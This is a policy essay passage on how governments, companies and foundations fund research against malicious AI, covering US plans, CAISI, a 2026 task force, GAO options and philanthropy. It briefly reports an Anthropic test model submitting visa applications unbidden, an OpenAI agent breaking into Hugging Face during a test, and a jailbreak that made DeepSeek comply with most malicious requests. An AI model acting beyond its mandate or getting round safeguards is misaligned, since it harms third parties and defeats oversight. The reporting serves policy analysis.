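In December 2024, a month before Donald Trump returned to office, Zelikow and colleagues proposed how to use that position. Zelikow, a historian, directed the commission on the September 11 attacks. His co-authors include Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA.

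### Company products and hostile weapons

The four authors treat checking companies' products and preparing for hostile states as separate jobs that need some of the same people.

Checking a product means testing a model that a company plans to sell, including for ways customers might misuse it. Government evaluators would report the dangers and write guidance on managing them, while elected politicians would decide whether the benefits justified the risks. Even voluntary guidance could affect companies through the courts. If evaluators had found that a model's dangers far outweighed its uses, people it harmed could cite that finding in lawsuits. The paper suggested that the damages might bankrupt even the largest companies.

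Preparing for hostile AI means working out what an enemy could build if it never intended to sell the result. A hostile state could train a model on stolen military data or police records that no company has. To understand such a model, evaluators would have to push the best existing models towards harmful abilities, and sometimes train models specifically "to do terrible harm". The argument for doing so, despite the moral difficulty, is that it may be the best way to find countermeasures and to learn what signs of similar work the intelligence services should look for abroad.

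Public money would probably add a lot here, because companies can't sell the results and don't have the government's intelligence about its enemies. But the work creates a new danger, since a thief can copy a harmful model more easily than a vial of anthrax. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, doubted that AI developers could reach the highest of five security levels without substantial government help.

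### Threats, countermeasures and preparedness

Their programme has three steps. Evaluators assess a threat, specialists develop countermeasures, and the government prepares the country to cope with an attack.

Suppose the evaluators want to know whether an enemy could use AI to damage a city's water supply. In an isolated laboratory, they train a model on pump manuals and find that it can work out a sequence of commands that would burst the pipes. They then design a device that blocks the sequence. Preparedness would mean installing the device at every water company, training staff to run the pumps by hand and storing spare parts.

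American biodefence follows much the same order, and it too can miss threats that nobody has listed. The paper called for evaluators to reduce that risk by experimenting widely with existing models straight away. It took no position on how soon AI might exceed human abilities.

The plans contain much less about preparedness than about assessment, and they don't explain who would pay the water companies. Installing a defence can be harder than inventing it, as it was with the PHP flaws.

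Under the plan, private companies would do most of the technical work, since no government could match their money or staff. Governments would pay them through long contracts, which are safer from annual budget disputes. The plan favoured a voluntary partnership in which companies could "flourish if they can perform". If companies refused to take part, the US president could compel them under the Defense Production Act, which also lets him claim scarce computer chips for defence.

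That arrangement would give the government a financial interest in the success of companies whose products it is supposed to test. Schmidt also invests in AI companies, so he might benefit from the policy. The paper partly addresses the conflict of interest by insisting that governments be able to check the companies' own tests, even when they can't afford to repeat them.

### The case for a coalition

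Under one proposal, allies would share this work because no country has everything it needs. Important parts of the supply chain for AI chips are in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. The researchers also come from many places, and might be more willing to help defend several countries than to give one an advantage.

The coalition would start with the American and British AI institutes, which had already tested models together. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would not join automatically. Each new member would have to be able to contribute and to keep secrets.

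A larger group of countries that supply AI hardware would discuss safety and might share the benefits of AI with states that accepted safeguards. China could join that group but not the defence coalition. The paper argues against waiting for a worldwide treaty because the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear arms agreement.

A coalition would also make each government less tempted to wait for another to pay, although its members would still have to agree on how to divide the cost. But each new member would add another place from which a dangerous model could leak.

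### The AI Action Plan and its research items

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (Ghavi and Katsuki, 2025) described the plan's strategic focus as keeping a competitive edge over China. Most of the plan concerns building data centres, removing regulation and selling American AI abroad, but it also includes research on defence.

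The largest research item is a DARPA programme to understand how models work, control them and make them harder to attack. CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would help. The White House also wanted agencies to invite academics to look for flaws in AI systems. NIST would consider turning an existing project on deepfake evidence into a benchmark for forensic laboratories. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre through which companies and agencies could warn one another about AI-related threats.

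This list covers both jobs Zelikow and his co-authors described, but the DARPA item combines defence against attackers with work on loss of control. The plan assigned tasks to agencies without giving them budgets, so agencies had to find the money themselves or ask Congress for it.

The NSF, which funds much of America's university research, was already paying for some relevant work. In 2023 it chose the University of California, Santa Barbara, to lead an institute that develops AI agents to defend computer networks, with a grant of $20 million over five years. That year it also awarded $10.9 million, partly from philanthropists, for research on making AI systems safe, which dealt mainly with accidental failures.

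The administration gave the NSF new tasks while proposing to cut its budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for 2026. Congress rejected most of the cut, as it did with the budget for biodefence. But researchers had to plan for months without knowing the final budget, which makes it hard to hire anyone for a five-year project.

### CAISI

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. It makes voluntary agreements with companies to test their models and focuses on demonstrable risks, such as models helping with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The department told it to examine foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

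In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The result is useful to a bank choosing a model, but it is weak evidence of what a Chinese intelligence service might build in private, which most worried Zelikow and his colleagues. Because CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business, it needs to publish enough detail for other researchers to repeat such comparisons.

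In 2024 Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on setting up the institute. Britain's AISI will have about six times that much, or more, in an average year under its 2025 settlement. But American evaluators can draw on the national laboratories, which have powerful computers and staff used to handling nuclear secrets. Zelikow and colleagues thought in 2024 that almost all the institutes were short of money and only beginning to learn how to test models.

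### The order of June 2026 and the cuts at CISA

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful AI models, although Trump had promised at the start of his term to free AI from government constraints. Anthropic's Mythos, which could find software flaws extremely quickly, had helped prompt the change.

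On 2 June Trump signed a weaker order than the one he had planned to issue two weeks earlier, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government. The order called for a voluntary scheme to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to the legal website Lawfare.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, says three agencies are responsible for setting up the classified tests: the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, water systems and government networks. CAISI's instructions from 2025 were to lead unclassified evaluations. Zelikow and his co-authors had hoped one civilian institute would be the hub for both kinds.

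CISA was poorly equipped to take on the work. The Brennan Center found that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA had also not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office. The White House then proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million, about a quarter of what it received in 2024.

CISA can probably still offer some meaningful defence against AI-assisted attacks, despite the Revolving Door Project's claim that it no longer can, because two-thirds of its staff remained and much of its work is passing on warnings from others. But the cuts matter more for malicious AI than one would expect from their size. A small water company has no security department of its own, and CISA is the agency meant to help it. No AI company will replace that help for free, so public funding provides a service that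 would otherwise be missing. Congress can still refuse the $700 million cut, although new staff could not quickly replace the experience already lost.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, executives from major AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that called for stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). That order explains the name of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Senators Cantwell and Rounds later asked to organise a repair challenge.

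Trump announced the task force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the vice president and the Treasury secretary are also members.

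Trump told the task force to coordinate the government's work on AI, keep the United States ahead of other countries, and deal with companies, consumers, religious groups and the operators of critical infrastructure. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other research that people could use for harm, and control of the models.

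Like the British package, the list leaves out fraud and sexual deepfakes. This is odd because Ferguson runs the task force, and his commission enforces the American law on removing intimate images and ran the contest on cloned voices.

Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government about break-ins, users who bypass safeguards, and other problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Nobody seems to have intended harm, so this was closer to loss of control than to malicious AI, but one reporting system can cover both. Britain's National Agentic Security Unit is also meant to cover both.

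The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its October meeting. Congress has given it no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it has to work mainly through its members' agencies and their budgets. It could persuade the Pentagon to fund research, for example, but it could not set up anything like BARDA, which needed an Act of Congress and a regular appropriation. A later president could also abolish the task force without anyone else's approval.

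### The 16 options of November 2026

The Government Accountability Office published GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) on 20 November. GAO reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a meeting of experts that lasted several days. It took its policy goals from those discussions and from existing laws, presidential orders and national strategies, then identified 16 options for meeting them:

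| Goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Improve guidance and practice | Make security requirements consistent; share more information about threats; close gaps in privacy protection; apply basic security measures better |
| Fill gaps in research | Study how to adopt AI safely for cyber security; develop ways to manage the identities of AI agents; expand testing environments |
| Govern AI tools throughout their use | Keep a predictable fallback; require human approval for actions with serious consequences; buy AI according to its risk; check its output before and during use; assess whether it adds value; give a senior official responsibility for privacy; restrict unpredictable AI in critical functions until someone certifies it |
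| Strengthen the workforce | Maintain existing skills; add expertise in AI |

GAO presents these as options and does not recommend one over another. The method is good for finding problems that people in the field already recognise, but less likely to uncover a threat outside existing policy, because many of the goals came from that policy.

GAO found no widely accepted way to measure how well generative AI attacks or defends a network. A hospital that wants an AI defender therefore has to trust the vendor or test the product on its own systems, where a mistake could shut down a ward. One research option, a shared testing environment, would address this by letting rival products face the same attacks on a realistic copy of a hospital's network. A government could use it for years, as other researchers have used the models and test beds from the IARPA and DARPA programmes on tampered AI.

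Identity management is a newer problem. Suppose a nurse asks an AI agent to arrange the week's shifts, and the agent uses the nurse's login. An attacker who takes control of the agent can open every patient record that the nurse can, and the log will show only the nurse's name. If the agent had a separate identity, the hospital could give it access to the rota alone, cancel that access after an hour, and see what the agent did. Managing identities gets harder when the agent passes part of the job to another company's agent.

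The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in a public comment in March that existing security frameworks don't fully cover such agents (FDD, 2026). It warned that attacks that once made an AI system give a wrong answer could now make it take a wrong action on the government's behalf. Companies that sell agents have some reason to solve this for their own customers, so public research would add more by developing a common method that works between companies.

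GAO's third research option, the safe adoption of AI for security, involves a trade-off because human approval makes a defence safer but slower. If an attack starts on one computer and the number of infected machines doubles every five minutes, it will reach 64 machines while an agent waits half an hour for a manager's approval. An agent that acts alone might contain the attack at two machines, but it might also cut off an operating theatre because of a false alarm. Researchers could find out which actions an agent can safely take alone, such as blocking an unfamiliar connection, and which need a person's approval.

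GAO's two examples of recent attacks show the limits of research. In one, from June 2026, attackers used several AI agents to test malicious software against different security products and look for ways round them. New detection methods might help against that. In the other, from February, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices on a large scale. The attacker had stolen passwords, and the devices had weak passwords and no second check such as a code sent to a phone. The defence against this already exists, so helping the owners switch it on would do more than a research grant.

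### The European Union

The European Commission pays for most of the EU's joint research through Horizon Europe, a programme that runs from 2021 to 2027. Commission officials draft the topics and representatives of the member states vote on them. Universities and companies then compete for the grants, usually in groups from several countries. The cyber security calls for 2025 offered about €90 million, of which €40 million was for generative AI that helps defend networks. Other topics included privacy tools and tests of post-quantum cryptography. Horizon Europe has also funded tools that help journalists detect manipulated pictures and videos. Protection from crime and cyber-attacks is a stated aim of the programme's civil security section.

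The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for the most capable general-purpose models, has its own, smaller budget for testing. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth up to €9.08 million in total to help evaluate risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control had a separate contract, so it is easier to distinguish from work on malicious AI than in the American plan. The office can act on the test results by ordering a company to reduce a risk. A total for the whole EU is harder to calculate, because the Commission publishes budgets by call rather than by threat, and national governments also fund their own research.

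The method gives smaller countries a say and spreads expertise across Europe. But officials may choose a topic more than a year before researchers start work, and a project often lasts three or four years. This timetable is acceptable for cryptography but too slow for detectors of cloned voices.

### Canada

Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. It shares the abbreviation CAISI with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute is part of the federal innovation department and divides its research between two bodies. CIFAR, a research charity based in Toronto, received C$27 million to fund independent scientists, and the National Research Council runs projects on the government's priorities, including cyber security.

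Malicious use is one of the concerns of Canada's AI safety institute, alongside bias and loss of control. In 2025 CIFAR gave C$700,000 to each of its first two research networks. One works on protecting courts from AI-generated evidence, and the other on AI that treats some dialects unfairly. At C$10 million a year, the institute costs roughly a tenth as much as Britain's, so it can't test every important model. Its money is probably better spent on a narrow problem that larger countries have neglected, such as forged evidence.

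### China

China has no single counterpart to AISI. In February 2025 several leading institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in international discussions. It is a network of existing organisations with their own budgets and research programmes. Zelikow and colleagues had expected China to set up a body of this kind.

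The Chinese authorities are explicitly concerned about malicious use. A national standards committee published an AI safety framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. It covers loss of control, as well as the use of AI to carry out cyber-attacks, commit fraud or get help with weapons. The framework advises developers and regulators but does not allocate money. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting basic AI research and strengthening the assessment of AI risks, but does not specify an amount of funding.

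Chinese research money comes from the National Natural Science Foundation, central ministries and city governments, so calculating a total would mean adding up many separate programmes. It would also be difficult to decide what to count, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the authorities also use it for political stability. Research on "AI safety" could therefore aim to stop a model from helping a fraudster or from criticising the government. A Western government would have to look at individual projects before comparing its budget with China's.

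### Civilian or security agencies

The main argument for giving security agencies the lead is that they know more about attackers. They can intercept an enemy's messages, and they have secure buildings and vetted staff. A civilian institute that has never seen a hostile state's AI may spend its budget preparing for the wrong attack. The United States has moved in this direction by putting an intelligence chief in charge of the task force and making the NSA one of the agencies responsible for classified tests.

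Zelikow and colleagues were sympathetic to security work but reluctant to overturn the American and British decision to put civilian institutes in charge. They thought civilian leadership would reflect a wider range of concerns and help keep political support among allies. American export rules for military technology can stop even friendly foreigners from working on a project, which is a serious problem in a field whose best researchers come from many countries.

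Trust is another reason for civilian leadership, as cryptographers' suspicions about the NSA's influence on NIST showed. If a security agency designed a test for backdoors, foreign companies might worry that the agency had designed the test to miss its own backdoors.

The two kinds of agency also have different priorities. An intelligence service concentrates on foreign states, whereas most victims of cloned voices and fake nudes are targeted by ordinary criminals or people they know. Intelligence services also have little experience of persuading a school or a small hospital to replace its equipment.

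Another question is whether the people who receive warnings should also threaten punishment. Zelikow and his co-authors wanted evaluators to keep their distance from regulators, so that companies could speak to them freely. The task force partly combines the two roles. Its leaders are asking companies for early warnings and have also told them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan. A company under no pressure might hide an embarrassing incident, but too much pressure might lead its staff to avoid investigating anything they would then have to report. Aviation has dealt with this by giving limited protection to pilots who promptly report their own mistakes, and AI companies could have a similar arrangement.

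Dividing the work by task seems better than choosing one leader for all of it. Security agencies could study hostile models and provide intelligence, while civilian bodies could test commercial products, fund open research and help hospitals and fraud victims. The difficult part is getting the security agencies' findings to the civilian bodies.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some secrecy is easy to defend. If a laboratory trains a model to damage water systems, publishing the model's weights would let anyone use it. Revealing how an agency learned about a foreign programme could expose an informant. Companies will stop sharing their designs with evaluators unless they know the evaluators won't pass them to competitors.

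How officials should handle a newly discovered weakness depends on whether somebody can fix it. If a trick gets past the safeguards of a model that runs only on its maker's computers, officials can tell the company privately and publish the trick once the company has blocked it. Google's security researchers do something similar with software flaws, normally giving the maker 90 days to fix them. Waiting for a fix doesn't work for an open-weight model, because nobody can update all the copies. Keeping the trick secret might delay attackers, but it also leaves the model's users unaware that they need other protection.

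Secrecy has drawbacks even when officials use it carefully. Outside researchers can't find mistakes in a test they have never seen. Two of them were able to break SIKE because NIST worked openly. Secret work also reaches fewer defenders. Several experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a major problem, and a small water company is unlikely to have anyone with a security clearance.

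Secrecy also hides waste. GAO could question the size of the anthrax vaccine order because its auditors could examine officials' reasoning. Auditors can have access to secret programmes too, but voters and independent scientists then have to trust what the auditors report.

In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that members of Congress had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models. Hiding the test questions from companies makes sense, but that doesn't justify hiding the scheme's budget, the kinds of harm it covers, or the number of models that have failed.

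A government could publish those facts every year and set a date for reviewing each secret result. It could also give the people who need a result a shortened version, such as a list of commands that a pump should never accept, without the model that found them. Allies would need more detail than the public, but less than the laboratory has. Even close allies could share the method for testing a dangerous model while keeping the model in one place.

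## Private and philanthropic safety research

A government planning research on malicious AI has to decide what it can leave to companies and foundations. Their spending on AI safety has grown quickly, but much of it goes to work on loss of control, and some of the largest sums are promises or discounts rather than cash.

### Promises, credits and payments

Most of the amounts below come from the funders' own statements. The Schmidt Sciences figures come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated list of funders, and the information on the OpenAI Foundation's approvals comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report.

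| Funder | Latest amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Commitments, some spread over several years |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | $1 billion in the eight months to December 2026 | Approved commitments, of which several hundred million dollars has gone out |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million | Grants not yet final when the foundation announced them in 2026 |
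| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidised access to its models, training and support |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in 2025, about $20 million in 2026 | Awards for 2025, an estimate for 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million by December 2025 | Money that its latest 11 grantees had received |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety and security in August 2026, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It has separately given more than $150 million for biosecurity in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, pays for a new organisation called Resolution to study alignment, so the $1 billion is a poor guide to how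 much it spends on defence against attackers.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held a stake in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, none of which the bulletin counts as AI safety. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). It has now approved that much, but for all its causes, including disease research and the effect of AI on jobs.

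The foundation's AI resilience programme covers biosecurity, cyber security, the safety of models and the effect of AI on young people. Zaremba, who heads the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was "working to finalize" the $130 million, but the bulletin describes the same sum as grants already made. The foundation has also promised a combined $25 billion for resilience and disease research, though The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money.

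*USD1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the pledge with the 5 per cent of assets that an endowment would have to give away each year. On assets of $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion. The foundation is not legally bound by that rule, and it would have to sell a lot of OpenAI shares to raise that much. Still, far more money could arrive within a few years, and Coefficient Giving says it is preparing the organisations it funds for this. A government planning a ten-year programme should allow for it too.

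The AI Safety Fund is much smaller, having raised a little over $10 million in all, about 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropists in October 2023. The same four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, which now runs the fund. The fund chose its latest 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

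These figures leave out what the companies spend on their own safety research. Outsiders can't easily see those budgets, so researchers have counted papers instead.

### What companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on making models unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted them into categories:

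| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability, which means working out what a model's weights represent | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
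| Small models that misbehave on purpose, for study | 1 |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may work against their developer | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues explained the pattern by asking how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback helps with all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult a customer and more likely to answer the question. But a company that builds a deceptive model to study it might alarm the public and give regulators a reason to act.

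They expected three subjects to progress slowly without outside money: misbehaving models, interactions between systems, and designs that are safe from the start. Britain's ARIA funds work on safe designs through its Safeguarded AI programme. Outside funders have also supported work on AI control, which the non-profit laboratory Redwood Research helped to pioneer. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

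The count has two weaknesses as evidence on malicious AI. It leaves out unpublished work, and companies might not publish research because it could help a competitor or a foreign government, because it could show attackers how to defeat a safeguard, or sometimes because nobody wants to take the time to write the paper. Delaney and colleagues also deliberately excluded research on protecting the world around the models, such as using AI to strengthen computer networks, so their figures can't show whether companies neglected it.

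Strauss, Moure and colleagues made a larger count with a wider scope in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They found that company research was increasingly about aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in use, such as misinformation, manipulation, or mistakes in medicine and finance.

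Strauss and colleagues attribute much of this to commercial motives, since a company may not want to publicise problems with its own product. But universities had no product to protect, and their figure was only 6 per cent. A shortage of data probably explains more of this, because companies hold the records of how people use their models and share few of them with outsiders. If so, government funding for universities will not change their figure much unless the government also gets them access to data.

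Most of those high-stakes problems also happen without an attacker. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies' risk disclosures concentrate almost entirely on malicious use and ignore harm from ordinary commercial use. The 4 per cent figure therefore does not measure the gap that a programme on malicious AI would need to fill.

### How private and public research differ

Private research tends to study the harm that the funder's own kind of product might do. When the AI Safety Fund asked for proposals in late 2024, one of its topics was synthetic content, such as fake pictures and voices. Judging by their titles, none of the 11 winning projects is about synthetic content. Most test or monitor advanced models and agents. The British government's planned tests of deepfake detectors focus on the people deepfakes hurt through sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation. But governments can overlook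 these victims too, as Britain did in its October package.

Companies and their partners mostly study the most advanced commercial models. The fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, addresses whether such models could help malicious people do dangerous work with viruses. Public agencies can study systems that matter less to those companies. DARPA's SABER programme, for example, attacks the AI in military aircraft and ground vehicles.

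An AI company's staff can see its models better than anyone outside can. Anthropic's Clio tool looks for patterns in customers' conversations while protecting their privacy. A university researcher who wanted to know how fraudsters use Claude would have to ask Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues point out that even Clio covered only people who used Anthropic's own app, not the customers of businesses that build Claude into their products. Britain's AISI can see more than a university can, but only with the companies' consent.

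Governments hold different evidence from AI companies, including victims' complaints to the FBI and secret intelligence about foreign attackers. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should share classified threat intelligence with AI companies. Victims' complaints could be just as useful. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write love letters to a pensioner, the company has the fraudster's requests and the police have the pensioner's complaint, but neither can tell that they belong to the same crime. A public programme could develop a way to match the two without exposing other users' conversations.

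Private funders can choose how much to publish. In November, OpenAI promised $2 million for a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the researchers will control their conclusions and publish negative findings. That is a good rule, but OpenAI did not have to adopt it. A government can make publication a condition of its funding, as DARPA did when it required teams in the AI Cyber Challenge to release their systems. But a government can also be more secretive than a company, so how much gets published depends on which agency pays.

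Foundations can fund research much faster than governments. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical Coefficient Giving grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. In the EU's Horizon Europe programme, more than a year can pass between the choice of a topic and the start of the research.

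But private money can be slow as well. The AI Safety Fund's last open call closed in January 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, and the Forum did not announce the grants until December. In between, the institute that managed the fund announced its own closure. Coefficient Giving's speed also carries a risk, since two people can make an expensive mistake together. A foundation that does so has wasted its donors' money, but a government would also have to explain the mistake to taxpayers and rejected applicants, which is why it consults more people first.

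### Why a developer protects its own model first

A company may work hard on its own safeguards and still leave the public poorly protected. For example, suppose criminals use AI to steal £500 million a year, £50 million of it with one company's model. If the company loses 20p through lawsuits and lost customers for each pound stolen with its model, it loses £10 million a year.

A filter that keeps criminals off the model costs £4 million a year, so the company gains £6 million by installing it. The filter doesn't help the victims if the criminals switch to an open-weight model.

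Suppose phone networks could install a tool that stops half of these frauds, whichever model the criminals use. It would cost £20 million a year and save victims £250 million. The AI company would save £5 million at most, and nothing if it already had the filter, so it would be irrational for the company to pay for the tool, even though the tool would do far more good.

The company has even less reason to worry about a rival's open-weight model. If criminals use that model for fraud, some customers may decide that the company's own closed product is safer. The rival may not pay either, because it can't recall the copies and may never learn who used them.

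Companies also have a reason to avoid repairing the damage for third parties, since paying to help a victim may look like an admission of fault. Delaney and colleagues describe a related problem with research into how models go wrong, which is that a court is more likely to find a company negligent if it demonstrably knew about a danger. They also point out that when several AI systems cause harm together, it is hard to say which developer is to blame. In a fraud, for example, one company's chatbot might write the script while another's software clones the voice, and each company could reasonably say that the other's product did the damage.

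### Help for outsiders

Companies sometimes help people who are not their customers. Anthropic has published a report on criminals who used Claude for recruitment fraud, malicious software, the collection of stolen passwords and networks of fake social media accounts. Police forces and rival companies can look for the same methods. Such reports are fairly cheap, because the company probably has to investigate these accounts anyway to close them, but they cover only what happened on its own service. Strauss and colleagues argue that Anthropic's findings did not lead to enough research on safeguards for models already in use, though papers are an imperfect measure of such research.

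OpenAI's Daybreak programme is a much bigger exception to the simple argument from incentives. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help for organisations that protect essential services. It is starting with American water utilities, electricity grids, state and local governments, community banks and non-profits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). A water company that uses the tools to fix its software will be safer from attackers using any model, including an open-weight model from one of OpenAI's rivals.

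OpenAI had other reasons to do it. One of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test in July, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Organisations that learn to defend themselves with OpenAI's models may also become paying customers. These motives don't make the tools less useful, but subsidised access, like other credits from AI companies, is worth less than the same amount in cash.

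Earlier schemes were smaller but followed the same pattern. OpenAI offered cyber security researchers grants in steps of $10,000, as credits or cash, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our cybersecurity grant program* lists projects at Boston University, to make language models better at finding and fixing flaws in code, and at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to design agents that respond to intruders on their own. The findings could benefit anyone, whichever company's model they use. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* named the first open-source security teams, vulnerability researchers and large businesses to join a scheme that gives trusted defenders access to its cyber models.

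Companies have reason to protect third parties when the protection runs on their own models. This incentive applies to much of cyber security, but not to repaying a fraud victim, testing a cloned-voice detector on several phone networks or helping a school get a fake picture removed.

The OpenAI Foundation may go further than the company. Zaremba wants to concentrate on defenders who cannot afford protection, and on biosecurity measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and systems that clean indoor air. Air filters do not need an OpenAI model, so funding them is real philanthropy on behalf of third parties. The foundation's plan to support independent bodies that evaluate the safety of models is more awkward, because a 1 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion, more than it pledged to give away in a year. Evaluators who depend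 on the foundation would have the same conflict of interest as Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has with the companies that give it credits.

### Whether public money replaces private money

Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore what companies are likely to do might waste money duplicating that work. This concern applies most to research on safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum is already developing a framework for "jailbreaks", the tricks that get round a model's safeguards, and says its cyber work will continue to focus on strengthening those safeguards. Government funding for the same research would therefore mainly save the Forum's members money.

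There may also be too few people to spend more money well. Coefficient Giving says that its growth depends mainly on staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries to compete for the best staff. If a government adds £50 million to a field with a fixed number of experts, some of the money will simply raise their pay. That should be a smaller problem over five or ten years, because higher pay attracts new people and grants can pay for their training.

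The public's loss from duplication depends on what the private funder does with the money it saves. If a government pays £10 million for a project that a foundation was about to support, the foundation can give the £10 million to the next project on its list, and the public loses only the difference in value between the two projects. A company that saves £10 million can spend it on anything, including a more dangerous model. Governments should therefore be more careful about replacing a company's money than a foundation's.

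One argument for public funding is that it sometimes attracts private money. Britain's Alignment Project nearly doubled in size as more donors joined, including OpenAI. But some of those donors might have paid for alignment research anyway, so the growth doesn't prove that the government's share attracted the rest.

A better argument is that some work has no private funding for government money to replace. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that individual AI companies cannot justify commercially, because the attackers are states. A company might sensibly pay only for enough protection to keep out criminals, since the extra protection against a foreign intelligence service mostly benefits the country.

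Private money can also replace public money. OpenAI's offer to water utilities overlaps with the work of CISA, the American agency that helps them with cyber security. The offer came in a year when the White House proposed another large cut to CISA's budget. The two decisions may be unrelated, but legislators could easily see the company's help as a reason not to restore CISA's funding. That would be risky, because a company can end a discount whenever its finances require it. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI's quarterly performance was almost 20 per cent below its internal projections.

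### Whether governments can hire the people

Zelikow and colleagues thought no government could match the companies' staff, and foundations now compete for the same researchers. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of Britain's AISI, will lead Resolution with $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That grant is larger than the roughly £100 million AISI might have for a whole year, including its share of the October package.

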